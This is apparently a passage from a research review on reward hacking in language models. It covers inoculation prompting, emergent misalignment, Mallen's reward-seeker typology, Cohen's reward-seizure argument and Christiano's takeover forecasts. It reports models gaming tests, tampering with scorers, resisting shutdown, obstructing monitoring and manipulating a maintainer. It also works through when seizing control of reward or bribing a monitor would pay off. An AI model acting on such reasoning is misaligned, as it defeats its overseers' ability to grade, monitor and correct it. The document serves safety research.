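Permission also changes the task. If a model is told that only passing the tests matters, cheating follows the instructions, and an obedient model earns full reward. In the earlier two-motivation model, this brings *e*, the share of episodes in which the grader and the task conflict, close to zero. Training then does not favor a signal-directed motivation over an obedient one. Højmark and colleagues similarly describe inoculation as a way to narrow the gap between intended and rewarded behavior. So the success of inoculation fits the distal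 and proximal hypotheses as well as the character account. But those two hypotheses do not explain why a model that cheats *without* permission goes on to frame a colleague.

Researchers could compare these explanations by training one copy of a model to cheat with permission and another to cheat without permission, then planting opposite beliefs about the grader in each. Training to cheat without permission has already made gpt-oss-120b much more responsive to such beliefs. If permission prevented both this responsiveness and the wider misconduct, the misconduct might partly come from pursuing the reward signal. If both copies followed the grader equally but only one framed its colleagues, a change of character would be the better explanation.

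### When the permission leaks

Inoculation often makes bad behavior depend on a trigger instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every prompt. The model behaved well without a system prompt but misbehaved under innocent prompts, including one that told it to be truthful. That prompt did not cause misbehavior in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

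In another of their experiments, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler in 31% of responses when asked their name in the format used in training. Inoculation with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" brought this close to zero in most runs, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the line back in the prompt. Models also called themselves Hitler in many responses when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters, which suggests that they had partly tied the behavior to the instruction's words rather than its meaning.

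Reinforcement learning for reasoning models differs from these experiments in two ways that seem to help: the model learns from its own answers, and it reasons before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both conditions by fine-tuning models on obviously false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for false answers. These are the rates of misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the training prompt was present:

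| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written after reasoning, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written after reasoning, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

The reasoning may help because it states an innocent motive, such as giving a wrong answer because the user wants one. Dubiński and colleagues ran small supervised experiments and did not test reinforcement learning, but they do suggest why Anthropic's results were better than theirs. Anthropic also tried to inoculate by rewriting finished episodes and fine-tuning on them, but this did not prevent wider misalignment.

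*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine bad behavior to prompts containing an invented "quarantine" word, which has no ordinary meaning that could overlap with other prompts, but every related cue the researchers tried still raised misalignment. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible repair by training an inoculated model to respond the same way with the old prompt as it does without it. In the UK institute's replication, a prompt that invited the model to hack led to the highest average misalignment, though Golechha and colleagues agreed in discussing the result that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to interpret.

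How well an inoculation works also depends on its wording. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which the user had always solved an arithmetic problem correctly, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could give a model permission to reward hack in advance, so that later training would need no special prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents (about 200 million tokens) in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. The model adopted this view by every measure they used, including defending reward hacking in debates and rating its own cheating more favorably. But when they then trained it to cheat, it became more misaligned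 than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without.

Even before reinforcement learning, the documents had made the model somewhat more likely to obstruct the monitoring system, though the result held when the researchers excluded that test. The researchers suspect that so much text about reward hacking strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and misalignment. Documents could also create a new association. After Llama was trained on documents saying that reward hackers favor consequentialist ethics, learning to cheat made it give more consequentialist answers to moral questions, an effect that did not appear without the documents.

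This is hard to explain with a simple version of the character account. If a model sincerely believed that good assistants hack, hacking should not make it see itself as bad. Either the belief was shallow, as Jose and Stastny conclude, or a model's description of an act is a poor guide to what it associates with the act. They tested one model in one environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

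### Harmless cheating

Some of the wider misconduct could come from the seriousness of the training examples. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues used harmless cheats. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three other models on about a thousand short tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. Each prompt described the grading method, and the example answer exploited it instead of doing the task well.

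The trained models cheated on new kinds of tasks. They chose graders who knew less when given a choice, and designed reward functions that gave them high reward when allowed to write their own. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to avoid being shut down.

One round of training seems to have produced both pursuit of the reward signal, as in the choice of an ignorant grader, and a change of character, as in the dictatorship. Tan and colleagues note that a control set of similar examples without the cheating did not cause wider misalignment. They also found that inoculating the cheating examples with the "malicious, evil assistant" line greatly reduced the wider misalignment, even though the examples contain no malice.

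But these models only imitated example answers and never received a reward, so the study can't show which motive reinforcement learning would have strengthened. The preference for ignorant graders could also be a learned preference for laxness rather than for high marks. Researchers could test this by offering a model a choice between an ignorant grader who gives everyone low marks and an expert who gives high marks for good work that the model can do. A model that pursues the reward signal should choose the expert.

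*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* measured how far training on minor cheating carries over to more serious cases, using 8,993 generated tasks that varied in how much harm a cheat would do and whether anyone was overseeing the model. After fine-tuning on cheats that did minor harm, a model cheated successfully far more often on tasks where the harm was serious. This could reflect a stronger desire for reward or a weaker concern for others. The prompts contained enough information to work out whether cheating could succeed, so a competent reward-seeker should cheat only where cheating can succeed, while a model that has come to see itself as a cheat might also try where it can't.

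### Learning to cheat from honest answers

A model can become more inclined to cheat without being trained on a successful cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included an incorrect test. They urged it in the prompt to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. It cheated 28% of the time. They then fine-tuned the model on only honest solutions, 146 in all, with the urging removed from the prompt.

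After training on honest solutions with the urging to cheat removed from the prompts, the model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the urging in, training on the same solutions made it cheat less. Removing the urging is roughly inoculation in reverse, because nothing in the training prompt then accounts for the model's thinking about special cases.

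The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. In about half of the training examples, the reasoning mentioned the tests, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass them. In some, the model considered a special case but decided against it. Fine-tuning taught the model to reason this way unprompted, and the reasoning sometimes ended in cheating. The effect also appeared when GPT-4o was trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after training, but the drop was smaller than when the training prompts kept the urging.

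Readers asked whether the automated judge had missed a few cheats. The researchers had found and removed two or three, and they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Training on the answers alone would be a better test, because if the increase vanished, the written reasoning would be the cause. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable.

Turner took the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. One reader replied that this was easier to show for written reasoning, which the model was trained to reproduce word for word, than for hidden computations. Training could lead the model to produce the same words through different internal computations. This objection seems right. The experiment also used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, and the researchers say the mechanism is almost certainly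 not why leading models cheat today.

The model seems to have shifted toward passing the checks rather than changed in character, since the study found more cheating of the kind the model had been reasoning about and did not look for blackmail or sabotage. The test suggested earlier for o3, in which a person judges the code and the tests no longer count, could show whether the model now tries to satisfy the grader or only to pass the tests. Either way, the experiment makes accurate grading less reassuring, because a grader that checks only the answer can reinforce dishonest reasoning when it rewards an honest solution.

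### Does training select among characters?

The best evidence for the character account comes from studying models' internals. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o that found an internal feature that became more active after training on bad examples. Strengthening the feature made the model misbehave more, and suppressing it made the model behave better. In pretraining text, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the training apparently drew on a representation of a bad character that the model had already learned.

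A model seems able to pursue reward without developing a bad character, which the account has trouble explaining. In the discussion of *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, a commenter described a model, apparently from the o3 training run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, that "generally seemed pretty reward seeker-y". Its researchers had found no misaligned persona and no misaligned answers on some of the tests from Anthropic's study. When the model did something wrong, it often seemed to tell itself in its reasoning that the act was allowed, much as an inoculation prompt would. It had also rarely succeeded in cheating during training, so it may never have had much evidence that it was a cheat.

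The account is also flexible enough to explain many results after the fact. Tan and colleagues caused wider misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This fits the account if the model learned to act like a contrarian who enjoys both bad music and cruelty, but few people would have predicted the result. For a fairer test, researchers could measure how often a pretrained model continues a description of one trait with another, record which traits go together, and then see whether training on the first produces the second.

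A model may also have more than one character. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* presents its results as evidence of *split personas*, in which a model plays a well-behaved character when a prompt looks like an alignment test and a ruthless one when it looks like automatically graded training. That would fit the model that behaved well in chat and sabotaged code. However, a reader found that the internal direction for automated grading had almost no overlap with a direction for ruthless as opposed to ethical behavior, so if a ruthless character does appear, the idea of automated grading must trigger it indirectly.

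Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of a model's behavior its characters explain. Networks that learn chess from scratch show that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior with no human character to draw on. Marks and colleagues also suggest that training might build a simple mechanism, which they call a *router*, that picks whichever character suits the situation. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could switch to a more entertaining character whenever users lost interest, even though none of its characters cared about engagement.

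A router trained on test scores could pursue the reward signal in the same way, by choosing an honest character where honesty scores well and a cheating one where cheating does. Asking the characters what they want would not reveal this. Giving the model new beliefs about the grader might not reveal it either. Marks and colleagues expect a router to be crude and to work mainly in situations like those in training, so it could follow reward closely on familiar tasks but not respond to a newly learned fact about what graders prefer.

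## Would a signal-seeking language model satisfy the reward-seizure argument?

If some language models pursue the grader's verdict, as the late o3 checkpoint seems to have done on many coding tasks, a bias toward the outcome would no longer block Cohen's argument. But his agent also cares about reward over a very long future, keeps that goal in every task, and wants a quantity it could set permanently by controlling the right machine. A model that writes single quotes because a grader scores them higher may have none of these traits.

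### What a reward-seeker might be after

In January 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research separated several goals that people tend to lump together as reward-seeking. A model might want *reward on the current episode*, the score that all its actions in the episode share. It might instead want the *return* on each individual action, which is the sum of the rewards from that action onward, with later ones usually counting for less:

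*G*<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γr*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + *γ*²*r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

Here *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at step *t*, and the discount *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. The model might instead seek *influence after training*. It would then try to become the version that does the work after deployment, even if that reduced its reward now.

Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, so a model that wants return behaves exactly like one that wants episode reward, and training cannot favor either. The two can differ when rewards arrive at several steps. In this invented example, a coding agent receives a reward after planning, after coding and after testing, and *γ* is 0.5:

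| | Planning | Coding | Testing | Episode total | Return on the planning action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed plan | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5.75 |
| Careful plan | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 3.5 |

A model that seeks the highest total plans carefully, while one that seeks the highest return on its planning action rushes. (Mallen uses "reward on the episode" only where there is one final reward, and the total is the natural extension to several rewards.) Without the discount, the total would be the return plus the rewards already received, so both models would choose the same actions unless they could change past rewards. Suppose that at the testing step of the careful plan, the model could skip the tests and raise the stored reward for planning from 1 to 10. The episode total would rise from 9 to 12, but the return on the testing action would fall from 6 to 0, so only the model that seeks the highest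 total would have a reason to tamper.

A model that cares only about the reward for its current action is also a poor candidate for seizing power, since almost no model could take over the world in one action. It would have to take risks in early actions in the hope that, once it controlled the reward, it would go back and reward them. If it were perfectly selfish at that later point, it would have no reason to do so. But Mallen points out that it would give up almost nothing by rewarding the earlier actions, so even slight goodwill would be enough, and he takes little comfort from this obstacle.

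### How long is an episode?

Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode need not match a single transcript. If developers score a model once for its code and again for confessing to any cheating, the confession is a separate episode. If work from many transcripts receives one joint reward, all of it is a single episode.

Episode length matters because seizing control takes time and may fail. Suppose that a model can earn up to 1 unit of reward per hour and earns a share *q* of that by honest work. Seizing control takes 1,000 hours, during which it earns nothing. With probability *p* it succeeds and earns the full amount from then on. Otherwise, its developers switch it off and it earns nothing more. In an episode of *N* hours, the attempt pays on average when

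*p* × (*N* − 1,000) > *q* × *N*

| Episode length | Chance of success needed if honest work earns 90% | If honest work earns 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 2,000 hours | Never worthwhile | 20% |
| 20,000 hours | 95% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 hours | Just over 90% | Just over 10% |

A longer episode makes the lost time matter less, but a model that already earns 90% of the possible reward should still never take a gamble with less than a 90% chance of success. A model with hopeless tasks has much less to lose. This may partly explain why the ExploitGym agents went to such lengths, since many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

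Mallen contrasts two models. The first receives its reward after building one training environment, which leaves little time for a takeover. The second treats its whole deployment as one episode, and taking over could plausibly be its best way to score well.

Cohen agrees about the short end of this range, and told Hear This Idea that "a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave this way", because experiments would use up too much of the time the agent cares about. But he warns that an agent that maximizes reward until a timer goes off might gain by breaking the timer. Designers should therefore ask how long that would take, which may be much less time than conquering the world. A myopic agent can still learn from every earlier episode while caring only about the current one.

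Ordinary training scores a language model's episodes separately, which gives the model no obvious reason to sacrifice reward in one episode for reward in another. But the model could still learn to want reward in all future episodes. If nothing it does in one episode affects the next, this goal leads to the same scores as wanting reward only in the current episode, so training data cannot distinguish the two, just as it could not distinguish the box from the camera. The two goals lead to different behavior when agents can leave messages for later runs, as OpenAI's agents did during training. If such messages raised later scores, training could strengthen the desire for reward in future episodes.

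### An end, a means or a habit of coding

Mallen cites Joe Carlsmith's distinction between *terminal* and *instrumental* training-gamers. Terminal training-gamers want reward for its own sake, while instrumental ones, or schemers, want it because high scores help them reach some later goal. Cohen's argument describes a terminal reward-seeker with a long horizon, which ends up guarding its signal forever. A schemer might seize power too, but it would have no use for the signal afterwards. Locking away the computer that stores the reward would therefore not remove a schemer's motive for seizing power.

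Mallen also describes a milder case in which a model still sees itself as a helpful assistant but has come to think that users want whatever earns reward. It would act like a reward-seeker on most tasks, but might behave better if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else. The late o3 checkpoint sometimes followed a reward hint even when the prompt said that nobody wanted it to. This is some evidence against the checkpoint being a model of this kind, unless it did not believe the prompt.

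A tendency that appears only in coding tasks would also be too narrow to satisfy the argument. Taking control of a reward and keeping it would involve persuading people, acquiring money and computers, and defending them for years. A model that thinks about graders only while writing code would probably lose track of the goal. The o3 results are clearest on short programming problems and weakest on the agentic exercises, so they are far from showing a goal that lasts through a long project. Still, breaking into a computer is a coding task, so even the narrow tendency could do serious damage within one episode.

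The answer also depends on what the model does once nobody is scoring it. Mallen distinguishes two kinds of reward-seekers. The first kind always acts on the possibility that it is in training, however strong the evidence against it. The second kind seeks reward less as it becomes confident that it is not in training. Training should somewhat favor the first kind, because the second will sometimes mistake training for deployment and put less effort into earning reward. But this pressure may be weak if models are never as confident of being in deployment during training as they are once deployed. After release, the second kind's other goals would have more influence on its behavior, which could make it either better or worse than it looked in training.

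### A grader's approval and a stored number

A model that wants its grader to judge its work favorably may flatter or deceive the grader, but overwriting the number in the training computer would not give it what it wants. Similarly, a student who wants a professor to admire an essay gains nothing by breaking into the records office and changing the grade. But a model that wants the stored number to be high does have a reason to overwrite it. Mallen gives the example of an AI that wants a high value for the reward that drives its weight updates. If it found a bug that let it overwrite this value, it would do so even if the tests still failed and the logs showed a low score.

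The difference is greatest in deployment, where there is often no grader. A model may then do what a grader *would* score highly, but it has no reward signal to seize or protect. The reward-seizure argument applies only if the signal physically exists and the agent expects to keep receiving it.

A model's desire for approval could turn into a desire for the score itself in several ways, the most direct being reinforcement. If a model occasionally alters its stored score and the altered score feeds into training, the update strengthens whatever led the model to alter it. Developers could also show a model its score while it works, as Cohen expects them to do for agents that must discover their goals as they go. A model that treats the displayed score as evidence of approval might become uncertain whether the approval or the display is what counts, and it would face the same choice as the agent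 with the sheet of paper.

Reflection could have a similar effect, though it is hard to predict in which direction. Mallen observes that "reward" has a clear meaning in a training run but not for an AI that fully controls its reward process, or that is deciding what to do with the stars. Such an AI would have to extend the concept or drop it. He also suspects that short-term goals tend to be replaced by long-term ones, because an AI that wants only reward now has little reason to preserve that desire. A model could therefore start with a short-term goal and end up with a different, long-term one.

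### What would count against each view

Cohen expects the danger to come from very capable agents and doubts that moderately capable ones would cause smaller versions of the same disaster. "If you don't take over the world, you get shut off," he told Hear This Idea, at least if you do anything that looks bad. An agent that merely set its own reward memory to the maximum would expect people to notice and switch it off, so a far-sighted agent would wait until it could stop them. On this view, good behavior from a moderately capable model is little reassurance. The ExploitGym attack does not fit this pattern well, because it drew the kind of attention that a patient planner would avoid. It looks more like the work of agents that cared about their current scores.

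Cohen also doubts that developers could use moderately capable reward-seekers to guard a stronger one. The stronger agent could offer to take over and give them all maximum reward forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. Mallen is more hopeful about monitors that care only about their current episode. Such a monitor gains nothing by protecting a misbehaving copy of itself, so it should report the misbehavior, at least while developers can still recognize it and reward the report. He grants that an offer like the one Cohen describes might work, and suggests deleting the monitor's records so that nobody could reward it later.

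Cohen's argument is conditional, so an agent that behaves well but does not meet one of its assumptions does not refute it. The argument would be wrong if a very capable, far-sighted agent that took the proximal hypothesis seriously had a reliable way to seize its reward and did not use it. Testing this outside a simulation would be dangerous, and a capable agent might recognize that it is in a simulation.

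Turner's position is easier to test. His prediction that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer would fail if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication met the conditions he set, including the 70% threshold and an attempt to influence the signal itself. A second prediction covers the possibility that the system is only imitating what it has read about AI. To refute it, researchers would also have to do one of the following:

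- replicate the result in a model that never trained on text about AI;
- show that it persists after they have reliably removed the stereotype of badly behaved AI;
- show by credible analysis that reinforcement learning alone produced the behavior.

Nothing described so far meets even the first set of conditions. The late o3 checkpoint followed a reward hint instead of the user's instruction, but only in a toy environment, and it did not interfere with the signal. The ExploitGym agents did try to deceive or tamper with a scorer, but only in one setting.

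Turner's conditions are also of little use for detecting some of the motives that Mallen fears. A model that seeks influence after training would refuse the forbidden reward if taking it might lead developers to replace the model, and this refusal would count as evidence for Turner's view. A model that seeks reward only on the current episode might meet every condition but lack the interest in the long-term future that Cohen's argument requires.

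Mallen considers reward-seekers safer than schemers in some respects. They have no reason to sabotage future models, and developers will probably notice them at first, for instance by making a credible offer that a strict reward-seeker would accept. In Mallen's "honest test", developers offer the AI full control of its own weights and training in an isolated container, though the AI may not trust the offer. These advantages are fragile because even a weak desire for long-term power could lead a reward-seeker to sabotage future models if it might lose almost no reward by doing so.

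His larger worry is how developers will respond to what they notice. Under competitive pressure, they might deploy a visibly misaligned model or keep training until the warning signs disappear, which could leave them with a model that hides its aims. One possible result is an influence-seeker, which may plan only as far as the next round of selection but would find taking control attractive once it was too powerful for anyone to replace. If researchers built a model to seek current reward and it refused the offer in an honest test despite believing it, that would be evidence against the first part of Mallen's view. Evidence against the second part would be developers repeatedly training reward-seeking away and getting models that also behaved well under kinds of scrutiny not used in training or selection.

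Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, gave a much broader warning in lectures in Toronto in November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and are in charge, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip". Days later, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was speaking as a private citizen.

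According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, warned that training encourages models to get high scores rather than to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano saying that models already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

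His main example does not depend on reward-seeking, though. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project, then invented a user of the software to pressure the project's maintainer. The agent could have wanted a high score or simply to complete the challenge. Either way, it tried to manipulate someone for one task, which suggests that a model does not need a long-term goal to start gaining influence over people.

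Even firm proof that language models do not pursue reward would therefore not refute Christiano, because some other goal could lead to the same result. Evidence about his forecast will also accumulate slowly. If someone else puts the risk for the coming year at 1%, a year without a takeover should lower the odds that Christiano is right rather than the other person by only about 9%. Three years of full-speed development without a takeover would halve the odds of his 50% estimate for that period relative to a forecast of 1%. If governments or companies slow development down, as he hopes, that estimate will never be tested.
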